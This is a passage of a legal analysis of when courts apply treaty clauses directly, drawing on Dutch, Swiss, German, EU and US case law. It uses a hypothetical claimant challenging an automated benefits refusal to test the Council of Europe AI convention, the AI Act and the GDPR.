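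The government disagreed. It told members of parliament, in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that neither the text nor the drafting history showed that states had intended Article 8(2) to have direct effect. It appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 10 October 2014.

The Supreme Court began with the parties' intention but reversed the government's question, asking whether they meant to exclude direct effect. Judges must interpret the clause by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention. If neither the text nor the history shows an intention to exclude direct effect, the answer depends on the content of the clause, so the treaty's silence did not help the state.

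On the clause's content, the court asked whether it was unconditional and precise enough for a judge to apply as it stands. The court used the phrase *objectief recht*, meaning law as rules, as opposed to *subjectief recht*, a person's own entitlement. So CAN did not need to show that Article 8(2) gave anyone a personal right to clean air. Karapetian (2016), in *The Hague Court Ruling of 14-09-2016*, describes this as a change of definition. The constitution's phrase "binding on all persons" had roughly meant that a clause must give people rights and duties, but since 2014 Dutch courts have used a definition from EU law.

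The government argued in effect that a clause cannot be precise if it lets the state choose the measures. The Supreme Court held that this freedom does not prevent direct effect if the treaty describes the required result unconditionally and precisely enough. Whether a court can apply the clause then depends on the context in which the claimant invokes it.

In this case the result was effective protection from tobacco smoke for everyone who enters, or wants to enter, an indoor public place, including a small café. According to the translated extract in Tobacco Control Laws, the exemption only required these cafés to put a sign on the door saying that smoking was allowed. The extract has "implicit enough" where the judges evidently meant "unconditional enough". A judge could see that a sign gave no protection from smoke without deciding whether ventilation, separate rooms or a total ban was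 the best method.

The court also accepted that a state may need time to carry out a treaty and can use interim measures that take account of other interests. But the 2008 rules had already banned smoking in small cafés, so the later exemption took protection away and could not count as a step towards compliance.

The exemption lost its legal force on the day of the judgment, and the smoking ban then covered every café in the country, as a government letter to the Tweede Kamer confirmed eleven days later. The judgment was easy to put into practice because a general ban already existed and applied again once the judges removed the exception. If the Netherlands had never banned smoking in cafés, the judges would have had to decide who was responsible for enforcement and what the fines should be, and they would almost certainly have declined. At most, CAN might have obtained a declaration that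 the state was in breach.

The same difference would matter to Lena if a treaty obliged the state to take effective measures to protect people from automated refusals that nobody reviews. If a Dutch statute required an official to review every automated refusal of a benefit, and a later amendment exempted claims for small amounts, a judge could disregard the amendment by the reasoning of 2014. If Dutch law had no review rule, the treaty clause would be much harder to use, because somebody would first have to design the review.

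### Where the tobacco treaty was too vague

Thirteen months after the smoking judgment, a court in The Hague refused to apply another clause of the same treaty. Under Article 5(3), parties "shall act to protect" their public health policies on tobacco from the industry's commercial and other interests. The Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation had collected many documents about frequent contacts between the industry and government bodies, including the health ministry, and argued that the state had breached Article 5(3) and the human rights to life and health.

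The district court ruled on 9 November 2015 that Article 5(3) was not precise enough to have direct effect, and compared it unfavourably with Article 8(2). Toebes (2015), in *Court decision concerning close ties between Dutch Government and tobacco industry*, describes how the ruling also prevented the foundation from relying on the article indirectly. The article was too imprecise to fill out the rights to life and health in human rights treaties, and the foundation could not bring it in through the general duty of care in Dutch tort law either. The judges did not examine whether the government's contacts with the tobacco industry broke the treaty.

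Both clauses contain the word "shall", and both leave the choice of measures to the state. But Article 8(2) describes a situation that a judge can check by visiting a café. Under Article 5(3), a judge would have to decide what a protected health policy looks like. It might allow no meetings with the industry, or only meetings on technical matters, or any number of meetings as long as officials publish the minutes. The foundation also wanted the court to make the state do additional things to keep the industry at a distance, whereas CAN had only wanted an exemption removed.

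Toebes is surprised that the court relied on Article 94 of the Dutch constitution, which gives treaties priority over conflicting legislation, when the foundation was complaining about conduct. The criticism seems fair. A court can sometimes decide that particular conduct falls short of a standard without defining the whole standard, and the documents might have allowed that here.

### The same clause, two answers

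CAN then challenged the smoking rooms that larger cafés still had, and this time the district court held in September 2016 that Article 8(2) did not have direct effect. It reasoned that the parties had not agreed on a total smoking ban when they wrote "measures". The treaty's governing body, made up of all the parties, had adopted guidelines in 2007 that called for completely smoke-free places, but the court disregarded them because they are not part of the treaty.

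Karapetian objects that judges should have used the guidelines. Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and the parties had adopted these guidelines unanimously.

The appeal court reversed the ruling in February 2018. It held that the guidelines did matter and rejected the state's argument that smoking rooms were a transitional measure, according to *Dutch Non-Smokers Association CAN v. Netherlands* (Tobacco Control Laws). DutchNews.nl (2018) reports that the court found that smoke inevitably escapes from the rooms, that cleaners breathe it in, and that non-smokers may feel pressure to join their friends inside. Since no level of exposure is safe, the rooms did not give the protection that the treaty requires. CAN lost on smoking rooms in other public buildings because it had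 not produced enough evidence about them.

The Supreme Court upheld this ruling on 27 September 2019. The same day, the state secretary for health told parliament in a letter that the ban on smoking rooms in cafés took effect immediately (*Tabaksbeleid*, Tweede Kamer, 2019).

Courts decide whether a broadly worded treaty clause has direct effect based on how a claimant uses it in a particular dispute, so a refusal in one case does not settle the next. A clause can also become more definite after ratification if the parties agree on what it means. The Conference of the Parties to the AI convention could clarify "adequate" as the tobacco guidelines clarified "protection", although a Dutch judge would have to apply the EU's criteria to that convention.

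### Switzerland and Germany

Swiss judges would probably be less generous. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court applies a treaty clause directly if it is definite and clear enough to be the basis for deciding an individual case. The clause must also concern the rights and duties of individuals and address the authorities that apply the law. The court does not apply clauses that only outline a subject, set out guiding ideas or leave the state considerable discretion, because it regards them as instructions to the legislature.

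In 1994 a Swiss court heard students' challenge to higher fees at the University of Zurich. It declined to directly apply the UN covenant they relied on, which commits states to make higher education accessible, in particular by introducing free education progressively. In 1997 the same court did directly apply Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children the opportunity to be heard in proceedings that affect them. Article 12 also begins by addressing states, but a judge can comply with it immediately by hearing the child.

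Under the Swiss formula, wide discretion over measures counts against a clause, whereas the Dutch formula allows it if the result is definite. A Swiss court could therefore well have decided the café case the other way. The Swiss formula matters more for the AI convention than the Dutch ruling does, because Switzerland has signed for itself and its judges will apply their own test. In Zurich, Lena's best chance would be a clause about what an official must do in her case, such as hear her or give her reasons. A clause about the systems the state must set up would probably fail.

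German courts ask whether a clause's wording, purpose and content make it definite enough to work like a national provision, without needing a further rule. The Federal Social Court applied this test in March 2012 to two articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. A man with multiple sclerosis wanted his public health insurer to pay for a drug against erectile dysfunction, which German law excludes from coverage. The court held that Article 25, which requires states to provide the health services that people need because of their disabilities, was too indefinite to apply directly. It held that Article 5(2), which prohibits all discrimination on the basis of disability, did apply directly. The man still lost, because the judges found that the exclusion was not prohibited discrimination.

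Courts in all these countries readily apply prohibitions of discrimination, for the same reason as in the French housing case. A judge can compare how people are treated without having to decide how much of something the state must provide.

### Are the judges making law?

The tests leave judges a good deal of choice, and scholars and politicians draw opposite lessons from that.

*The Duality of Direct Effect of International Law* (Nollkaemper, 2014) describes direct effect as both a sword and a shield. As a sword, it lets a court use a treaty to protect someone whom national law does not. It can also protect rights against a later change of government, which is one reason countries leaving authoritarian rule, such as Japan after 1945 and several Eastern European states after 1989, opened their constitutions to treaties. As a shield, it gives courts a respectable legal reason not to apply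 a treaty. A judge who finds that a clause is too vague, or that it gives private parties no rights, never has to consider whether the government broke it.

According to Nollkaemper, the requirements for direct effect are demanding enough that strict judges can turn a monist system into something close to a dualist one. International law mostly lets national courts decide whether to use direct effect to apply international law or to keep it out, so he regards the choice as political even when judges present it as a technical reading of the text.

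The 2015 ruling on Article 5(3) fits his description well, since evidence was available and the court did not reach it. It is harder to establish how common this is worldwide. In a database of more than 1,100 national cases, Nollkaemper finds instances of direct effect in about 30 states outside the EU. Over 60% of the reported cases involve human rights. Those figures count cases in which courts applied a treaty, so they cannot show how often courts refused. His review also leaves out Europe, though he thinks similar considerations may apply there.

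A week after the 2013 appeal ruling on small cafés, two members of parliament from the governing liberal party questioned the government about international law interfering with Dutch health policy (Rutte and Taverne (2013), in *Vragen van de leden Rutte en Taverne*). They asked whether public health isn't primarily a national responsibility when no cross-border issue is involved. The government agreed that it is, but answered that the state must still respect its international obligations.

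One of the two was Joost Taverne, who had proposed the amendment to Article 94 the year before. One of his examples was a case about the SGP, a small Calvinist party that did not let women stand for election. The UN convention on discrimination against women obliges states to take "all appropriate measures" against discrimination in political life. In a paper that the Tweede Kamer published, Taverne complained that the Supreme Court had found in 2010 that this clause bound everyone, although under existing case law such a clause would not do so automatically. The court had linked the clause to the monopoly that political parties have on putting up candidates. In his view, the judges had turned a policy instruction to the state into a rule of law.

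The objection has some force, because "appropriate" does not define a result and someone has to decide what it requires. But the Supreme Court was more restrained than the objection suggests. It held that the state had to act against the party's exclusion of women, and it declined to order any particular measure because choosing one required a political weighing of interests.

Chébti also replies that the proposal rests on a false premise, that Dutch judges are less and less restrained in applying treaties. In a report of the Tweede Kamer (2014), the Labour members of the lower house sympathised with the wish for a more active parliament but thought Taverne had chosen the wrong means.

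Defenders of the courts can also argue that parliament approved the treaties. This argument used to be weaker than it sounds, because the Dutch parliament could approve a treaty tacitly, by letting the deadline for an objection pass. The *Memorie van toelichting* (Raad van State), the explanatory memorandum to the reform that took effect in 2017, acknowledged that even treaties with clauses that bind everyone could be approved this way. It predicted that judges would have more to go on if parliament always voted expressly on such treaties.

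The charge that judges were making law is weak for the small cafés. A bill to end their exemption was already before the Senate when the Supreme Court ruled, so the judges were at most slightly ahead of parliament. Critics have a stronger case on the smoking rooms. Parliament had allowed the rooms, and the appeal court relied partly on guidelines that the parties' delegates had adopted at a conference and that no parliament had to approve. KHN (2018), the trade body for Dutch hotels, restaurants and cafés, complained that the judges had found it "very easy" to call the required result unconditional and precise. KHN had a commercial interest in the rooms, but the district court had agreed with it on that point in 2016.

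## When EU law lets people rely on an international agreement

If Lena lived in an EU country, the judge would apply the EU's test, rather than a national one, to the AI convention. That test comes from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose interpretation of EU law is final.

### Above the AI Act, below the founding treaties

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. In *Haegeman* (1974), the Court of Justice held that the provisions of such an agreement are an "integral part" of Community law from the day it enters into force, so they don't have to be copied into a regulation first.

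*The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law* (Gallo and Labus, 2025) reviews about 100 cases on the subject. It places the EU's international agreements below the founding treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but above ordinary EU legislation. Once the AI convention is in force, it will therefore outrank the AI Act, and no later regulation will be able to override it, unlike in Germany, where a later statute can override a treaty.

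Despite this high rank, the Court lets people use an agreement to challenge an EU law only if the relevant clause has direct effect. A national judge must also find direct effect before setting aside a national statute. Gallo and Labus think the requirement is hard to justify for challenges to EU laws. People can challenge a regulation under the EU's founding treaties without showing direct effect, and the Court has never properly explained why agreements should be different.

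National judges who are unsure can ask the Court of Justice for a ruling, and courts of last instance generally must. The Court wants agreements to have the same effect throughout the EU, so the Dutch Supreme Court and the French Conseil d'État could not differ on whether a clause of the AI convention is enforceable.

### Looking at the agreement as a whole

The Court set out most of its test in *Kupferberg* (1982). A German company had imported fortified wine from Portugal, which was not yet in the Community, and had to pay a duty on the alcohol although some domestic producers paid a reduced rate. A 1972 trade agreement between the Community and Portugal barred each party from using taxes to discriminate between its own products and like products from the other. Several governments, and the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, argued that an importer could not rely on this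 clause.

The agreement had a joint committee to deal with problems, and it allowed the parties to depart from some of its rules in special circumstances. The Court held that neither feature was enough to keep judges out. Portuguese courts might also refuse to apply the agreement directly, but the Court did not regard that in itself as a lack of reciprocity. Nothing in the nature or structure of the agreement therefore stood in the importer's way. The Court then turned to the clause, found it unconditional and precise, and gave it direct effect. (It went on to interpret "like products" narrowly, so the importer had no guarantee of the lower rate.)

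Judges first examine the nature and broad logic of the agreement, then ask whether the clause is clear, precise and unconditional. In later cases they have sometimes reversed the order, which makes little practical difference because a claimant has to pass both stages.

In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that required member states to penalise ship pollution caused by serious negligence. They argued that this was stricter than the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allowed. The EU is a party to that convention, but the Court would not test the directive against it because of the nature of the agreement. The convention balances the interests of coastal states against those of the states whose flags ships fly. A ship enjoys freedom of navigation because of its flag, and the convention generally gives private individuals no independent rights. The organisations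 also relied on MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. That argument failed at an earlier step because the EU is not a party to MARPOL, although all the member states are.

The AI convention should do better than the law of the sea on this point, because it aims to protect human rights and refers to the persons affected by AI systems. But its form as a framework convention weakens the case for direct effect. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the feasibility study that led to the convention. The study distinguished an ordinary convention, which imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to persons, from a framework convention, which lays down "broad core principles and values" and gives states considerable discretion. It gave three reasons for preferring a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature,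 more states would join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. A lawyer arguing against direct effect would cite that study.

The Court's record is also discouraging. According to Gallo and Labus, it has found clauses with direct effect in many bilateral agreements but in very few multilateral ones, including the successive agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and the Montreal Convention on airline liability. This pattern is not a rule, and it exists partly because bilateral agreements often repeat clauses from the EU's founding treaties, which judges already know how to apply. The AI convention has no such model in those treaties.

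### Looking at the clause

The standard formulation of the test is in *Demirel* (1987), where the Court asked whether the provisions at issue contained a clear and precise obligation that did not depend on any further measure. Meryem Demirel, a Turkish woman, had joined her husband in Germany on a visitor's visa, and the city where they lived ordered her to leave when it expired. She relied on the association agreement between the Community and Turkey, in which the parties agreed to be guided by the Community's own rules in gradually introducing free movement of workers. The Court held that she could not use these clauses against the order because they only set out a programme, and the body responsible for adopting rules on free movement had adopted none on family reunification.

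That body, a council with members from both sides, adopted binding decisions on the employment of Turkish workers. In *Sevince* (1990) the Court held that such decisions can have direct effect under the same conditions as the agreement. A vague treaty can thus produce enforceable rights later if it creates a body with the power to make rules. The Conference of the Parties to the AI convention will have less power. It can make recommendations on interpretation, which might influence a judge but could not create rights.

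The Court gave direct effect to a clause in a multilateral environmental treaty in the *Étang de Berre* case (2004). Fishermen complained that a hydroelectric station belonging to Électricité de France (EDF) was damaging the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille, by discharging large amounts of fresh water into it. A protocol on pollution of the Mediterranean made discharges strictly subject to authorisation by the national authorities, taking account of criteria in an annex, and the fishermen argued that EDF had no authorisation. The Court held that they could rely on the protocol. The authorities could decide whether to grant an authorisation and on what terms, but a discharge without one was unlawful, and a judge could check whether EDF had one.

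Lena would be in a similar position if the AI convention required an official to approve each scoring system before an agency used it. She would only need to persuade a court that nobody had approved the system, not that it was bad.

In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), American airlines and their trade association relied on several agreements, with different results, to challenge an EU directive that brought flights to and from EU airports into the EU's emissions trading scheme. One was the Kyoto Protocol, under which developed countries were to pursue lower aviation emissions through the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Court held that the parties could meet their Kyoto commitments in the manner and at the speed they agreed on, and that the aviation clause was not precise or unconditional enough for a private claimant to rely on.

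The airlines also cited the "Open Skies" agreement between the EU and the United States. The Court let them rely on several of its clauses, including one that exempted aircraft fuel from certain charges, because the agreement was meant to benefit airlines directly. The Court then found that the directive did not breach those clauses. The airlines' argument under the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, failed because the EU is not a party to it.

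### When a clause refers back to national law

Treaty drafters often add that a duty applies "in accordance with domestic law". The Court does not always treat such phrases the same way, and the AI convention has many of them.

In *Simutenkov* (2005), a Russian footballer in Spain challenged rules that limited how many players from non-member countries a team could field in national competitions. The EU's partnership agreement with Russia prohibited discrimination against lawfully employed Russian workers in their working conditions, subject to the laws and procedures of each member state. The Court held that this qualification did not let Spain make the prohibition meaningless. The prohibition had direct effect, and Spanish judges could disapply the limit.

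In 2011 a claim failed because of a similar qualification. Slovakia was considering exceptions to the protection of the brown bear, and an environmental association wanted to take part in the proceedings and challenge the outcome. It relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental matters. Under Article 9(3), members of the public must have access to procedures for challenging breaches of environmental law, "where they meet the criteria, if any, laid down in" national law. The Court held that this clause has no direct effect, because it depends on a further measure by each state.

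The two cases differ in what national law decided. Spanish law could regulate how foreigners worked, but the ban on treating them worse had a fixed meaning that a judge could apply by comparing them with Spanish players. Slovak law decided who could sue at all, and a judge who applied Article 9(3) directly would have had to write the criteria for that. The association still got much of what it wanted, because the Court told Slovak judges to interpret their procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the association could sue.

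In *Protect* (2017) the Court went further. An Austrian environmental group opposed a permit for a ski resort to take water from a stream for artificial snow, but Austrian law barred it from the case because it had not objected in time. Article 9(3) still had no direct effect, but the Court combined it with the Charter right to an effective remedy, because the group was trying to enforce an EU law on water. If the Austrian judges could not interpret their rule accordingly, they had to disapply it. This is probably the Court's most promising precedent for the AI convention. A person trying to enforce a right under the AI Act could similarly combine the convention's provisions on remedies with the Charter, which has the direct effect that the convention lacks. The argument would not help someone who has no right under EU law.

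*Glatzel* (2014) is the least encouraging case for anyone who wants to rely on the AI convention alone. Wolfgang Glatzel, a German driver who was almost blind in one eye, was refused a licence for heavy vehicles because an EU directive set a minimum standard for the weaker eye. He argued that the directive discriminated against him, and the referring court asked about the UN disability convention, which the EU has joined. The Court held that he could not use the convention's provisions to challenge the directive because they depend on further acts by the parties. It upheld the directive under the Charter on grounds of road safety.

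Two years earlier, the German Federal Social Court had directly applied the discrimination ban in the same convention. The Court of Justice instead gave weight to the general clause in Article 4, which commits the parties to adopt "all appropriate legislative, administrative and other measures". Article 1 of the AI convention uses nearly the same words. An EU judge who followed *Glatzel* could reject most claims under the AI convention by quoting Article 1.

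### Why trade law is different

The Court has been strictest with the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Portugal v Council* (1999), Portugal asked it to annul a Council decision approving deals with India and Pakistan that opened the EU's textile market further. Portugal argued that the decision breached WTO rules. The Court held that, in principle, it does not review EU measures against the WTO agreements, even when a member state brings the case.

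One reason is that the WTO system leaves room for negotiation. A member that has broken the rules may offer compensation while it looks for a solution. If judges struck down the offending law, the EU's negotiators would lose that option.

The other reason is reciprocity. Courts in some of the EU's most important trading partners do not test their own laws against WTO rules. If EU courts did, the EU's institutions would lose the "scope for manœuvre" that their counterparts abroad have. The Court had refused to give this argument much weight in *Kupferberg*, but it said WTO agreements are different because they consist of "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements".

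There are two narrow exceptions, named after cases about the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Under *Fediol* (1989), the Court will review an EU measure against specific trade provisions if the measure expressly refers to them. Under *Nakajima* (1991), it will do so if the EU legislature meant the measure to implement a particular trade obligation. Gallo and Labus report that nobody has yet used *Fediol* successfully under the WTO agreements, and that *Nakajima* has worked only for the rules on anti-dumping duties.

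The exclusion also covers treaties that the WTO agreements incorporate. Labus (2025), in *Sul mancato effetto diretto e indiretto degli accordi internazionali nell'ordinamento dell'Unione*, analyses the Court of Justice's Grand Chamber judgment in *KaiKai* of 27 February 2024. A company applied to register designs and claimed priority from a patent application filed almost a year earlier. The EU regulation allowed priority claims only within six months and did not mention patents. A lower EU court had used the Paris Convention on industrial property to fill what it saw as a gap. The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment, holding that the company could not rely directly on the Paris Convention and that judges could not use it to replace the regulation's clear wording.

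Opponents of direct effect could try to extend the reciprocity argument to AI. British and Norwegian judges will not apply the AI convention unless a statute enacts it, so direct effect would expose authorities in the EU to claims that their counterparts abroad do not face. The argument ought to be weaker here than in trade, because the parties to the AI convention promised to protect people within their own jurisdictions rather than to exchange market concessions. But the Court has refused direct effect to several non-trade treaties without relying on reciprocity, so a claimant who defeated the reciprocity argument might gain little.

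The two exceptions are unlikely to help either. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before it had signed the AI convention, so it is hard to show that the legislature was implementing a particular clause of the convention. In 2015, the Court declined to extend the exceptions to Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention when Dutch environmental groups asked it to review an EU regulation on access to justice.

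A claimant's chances also depend on whose law they are challenging. According to Gallo and Labus, the Court usually recognises direct effect against national measures and resists it against EU acts. They find this asymmetry troubling and regard many of the refusals as more political than legal. In AI cases, someone contesting a national benefits agency's decision would therefore start with better odds than a group asking the Court to strike down part of the AI Act for being too lenient.

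### What the EU decided when it joined the AI convention

The Council of the European Union approved the convention on 21 April 2026 in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Under Article 3, the convention "shall be implemented in the Union exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law, where applicable. The 2024 decision on signing the convention contained nearly the same sentence.

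Part of the reason is that, under the founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, which fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems in the EU. The Council of the European Union agreed and concluded that only the EU should become a party.

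The Council wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well, although the EU alone would still have competence in the field. Even then, the Court of Justice would almost certainly make the final decision on direct effect.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The declaration does not cover Lena's case, because her benefits agency is a public authority and every party must apply the convention to public authorities. It would be a serious obstacle to a claim against a company. Even without it, Gallo and Labus note, the Court has never settled the general question of whether people can rely on EU agreements against private parties.

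The word "exclusively" has two possible meanings. It may concern only legislation and bar member states from passing their own laws to carry out the convention. Or it may mean that people can enforce the convention only through the AI Act and similar laws, so judges should never apply the convention itself. The decision does not mention courts or individuals. Many recent EU trade agreements expressly rule out direct reliance in court, so the EU's negotiators and the Council know how to exclude it when they want to.

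Even on the wider reading, the statement probably does not bind the Court. In *Kupferberg* the Court accepted that the EU's institutions may agree with the other party what effect an agreement will have in their legal systems, and that judges must decide if they have not. The Council's decision is a unilateral EU act, and it ranks below the convention. In *Katsivardas* (2010) the Court also held that the type of act by which the EU approves an agreement does not affect whether the agreement has direct effect.

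But the Court would still take the statement into account. When the Council approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it stated in a recital that people could not directly invoke them in court. In *Portugal v Council* the judges reached that conclusion by their own analysis and then remarked that it matched the recital. Gallo and Labus write that the Court decides case by case where neither the agreement nor a Council decision settles the matter, which suggests that a Council decision might settle it. For the AI convention, the Court would most likely refuse direct effect because of the convention's wording and cite the Council's decision as confirmation.

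The convention would still be part of EU law and would bind the EU's institutions and member states. Judges could use it to interpret the AI Act, but Lena would have to look to the Act itself for a right she could enforce.

### What the AI Act gives a person like Lena

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national statute. Most of it puts duties on companies and public bodies, and regulators enforce those duties. Two articles give individuals rights.

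Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the body that used the system must then give them clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, as in Lena's case. The right applies even though a caseworker signed the refusal.

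Article 86 is much closer to an enforceable rule than anything in the convention. A judge can tell who owes Lena an explanation and whether the one-sentence letter she received provided it. But the article entitles her only to an explanation, not to a new decision or a better system.

She may also have to wait a long time for it. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date, and none of the exceptions covers Articles 85 and 86. So the right to an explanation formally exists already. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, which were due to apply from the same date. For systems listed in Annex III,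 they now apply from 2 December 2027.

An agency could therefore argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86. Lena could answer that Annex III already exists and that the legislature left Article 86 out of the postponement. The agency probably has the better argument, because a system listed in Annex III becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

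The delay can be much longer for older systems. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for their use. If Lena's agency keeps its current scoring system unchanged, she may have no right to an explanation under the Act before then.

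The AI convention could enter into force in the spring of 2027 if enough states ratify quickly. The EU would then have a duty to the other parties to comply with it for several months, or for years in the case of older public systems, before the main rules meant to carry it out applied. Another party could complain about that delay. Lena could not get around the dates by citing the convention unless the Court gave one of its clauses direct effect, because judges cannot interpret a start date of December 2027 to mean an earlier one.

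Article 85 lets any person with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI systems. The complainant need not be a victim, so an advocacy group can complain too. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision or remedy. Until the high-risk rules apply, there will be fewer breaches to complain about. Lena could complain now if the agency used a practice the Act already bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

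Under the Digital Omnibus, some complaints now go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office has sole responsibility for supervising certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can act on an Article 85 complaint even before it opens a formal investigation, and it can impose fines. If a national authority asks it to look into such a system, it must reply within four months whether it will act, but the new provisions set no deadline for answering an individual. A complaint about how a benefits agency uses one of these systems would still go to the national authority, because the AI Office's sole responsibility generally covers the companies that supply the systems and not their customers.

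### The data protection route, which is open now

Lena does not have to wait for the AI Act, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The Council listed it among the laws that overlap with the AI convention. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

An agency would reply that a caseworker took the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it relies heavily on it. A caseworker who saw little besides the score would fit that description fairly well. National law may still authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards.

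On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests involved. Under that judgment, Lena could ask the agency today which of her data produced the low score and take the answer to the judge who hears her appeal.

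## Self-executing treaties in the United States

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and obliges state judges to follow them. But American courts apply a treaty clause only if it is self-executing, and few clauses in recent treaties are. If Lena were appealing her refusal in the United States, and the country had ratified a treaty on automated decisions, she would probably lose even if she cited the Supremacy Clause.

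### The Florida land cases

The framers wrote the Supremacy Clause partly because the states had been ignoring treaties. The 1783 peace treaty with Britain promised that creditors on either side would meet no legal obstacle to recovering their debts, but a wartime Virginia statute had let people pay what they owed British creditors into a state fund instead. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court held that the debtor still owed the money, although Congress had passed no law to carry out the treaty's promise. Justice Stephen Breyer cited this history in his dissent in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) to argue that the founders expected treaties to take effect without further legislation.

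The Court took a narrower view in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). The United States believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 reached east to the Perdido River (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, *Foster v. Neilson*). Spain disagreed and kept granting land in the disputed strip. It ceded Florida in 1819 by a treaty whose English text provided that Spain's earlier land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Two men who claimed a tract under an 1804 Spanish grant sued the man who occupied it.

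Chief Justice John Marshall held that American courts must treat a treaty like a statute whenever it "operates of itself", with no need for further legislation. If a clause promises that a government will do something later, it is addressed to the political branches, and courts cannot enforce it until Congress acts. Marshall read "shall be ratified" as such a promise. Congress had not ratified the grants, so the claimants lost.

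Four years later the Court considered the same article again in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). Juan Percheman claimed 2,000 acres in Florida under a Spanish grant, and this time the justices saw the Spanish text of the treaty, which was as authoritative as the English. The Spanish meant roughly that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Marshall now concluded that the treaty had confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", so Percheman won without any act of Congress.

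An AI treaty could easily reproduce this ambiguity. If it provided that automated refusals "shall be subject to human review", a judge could take this to mean that every refusal needs a review from now on, or that governments will arrange reviews later.

### Weighing factors

*Foster* gave judges little guidance on how to tell whether a treaty was self-executing, and by the 1970s federal appeals courts were weighing lists of factors. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard a case brought by residents of the Pacific island of Saipan who opposed an airline's plan to build a hotel on public land. The United States governed the island under an agreement with the United Nations and had promised to protect the inhabitants against the loss of their lands. The judges considered the agreement's purposes, whether suitable domestic procedures existed, whether the islanders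 had other ways to enforce it, and the social consequences of ruling either way. They held that courts could enforce the agreement, but sent the islanders to the territory's High Court first. The promise was vague, but the judges thought it no vaguer than "due process of law", which courts regularly interpret.

The Seventh Circuit used a similar list in 1985 and reached the opposite result. An American woman sued the Soviet Union because it had refused to let her husband emigrate. She relied on the UN Charter and on the Helsinki Accords, a political declaration that 35 governments had signed in 1975. The court also considered the consequences of letting private people sue and whether judges could resolve such a dispute. It held that neither text was self-executing.

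The judges in the Saipan case might have been willing to enforce a treaty clause on "adequate transparency" in AI systems. But under these lists, the outcome depended a good deal on which judges heard the case, and the Senate could not know in advance what it was agreeing to.

### Medellín: "undertakes to comply"

In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court again focused on the treaty's wording. Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murdering two teenage girls. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations entitled him to have the Mexican consulate told of his arrest, but the local police never told him about this right. He raised the violation too late under Texas procedural rules.

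Mexico then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. In *Avena* (2004) the ICJ held that the United States had breached the convention. It ordered American authorities to review the convictions and sentences of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, regardless of state deadlines. Everybody in the later case agreed that this judgment bound the United States internationally, but they disagreed about whether a Texas court had to obey it.

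Five of the nine justices, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that it did not. The duty to obey the ICJ comes from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority interpreted those words as a promise by governments to act later. Article 94 does not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply, and nothing in it is addressed to national courts.

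The rest of Article 94 strengthened that reading. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the other party may turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority reasoned that the president and the Senate had counted on being able to refuse to comply, and that if ICJ judgments were automatically American law, there would be "nothing to veto". The justices also gave weight to the government's consistent view that these treaties did not create enforceable federal law, and noted that Medellín's side had not identified any country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

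The U.S. Supreme Court's general rule is that a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed an implementing law, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on that basis.

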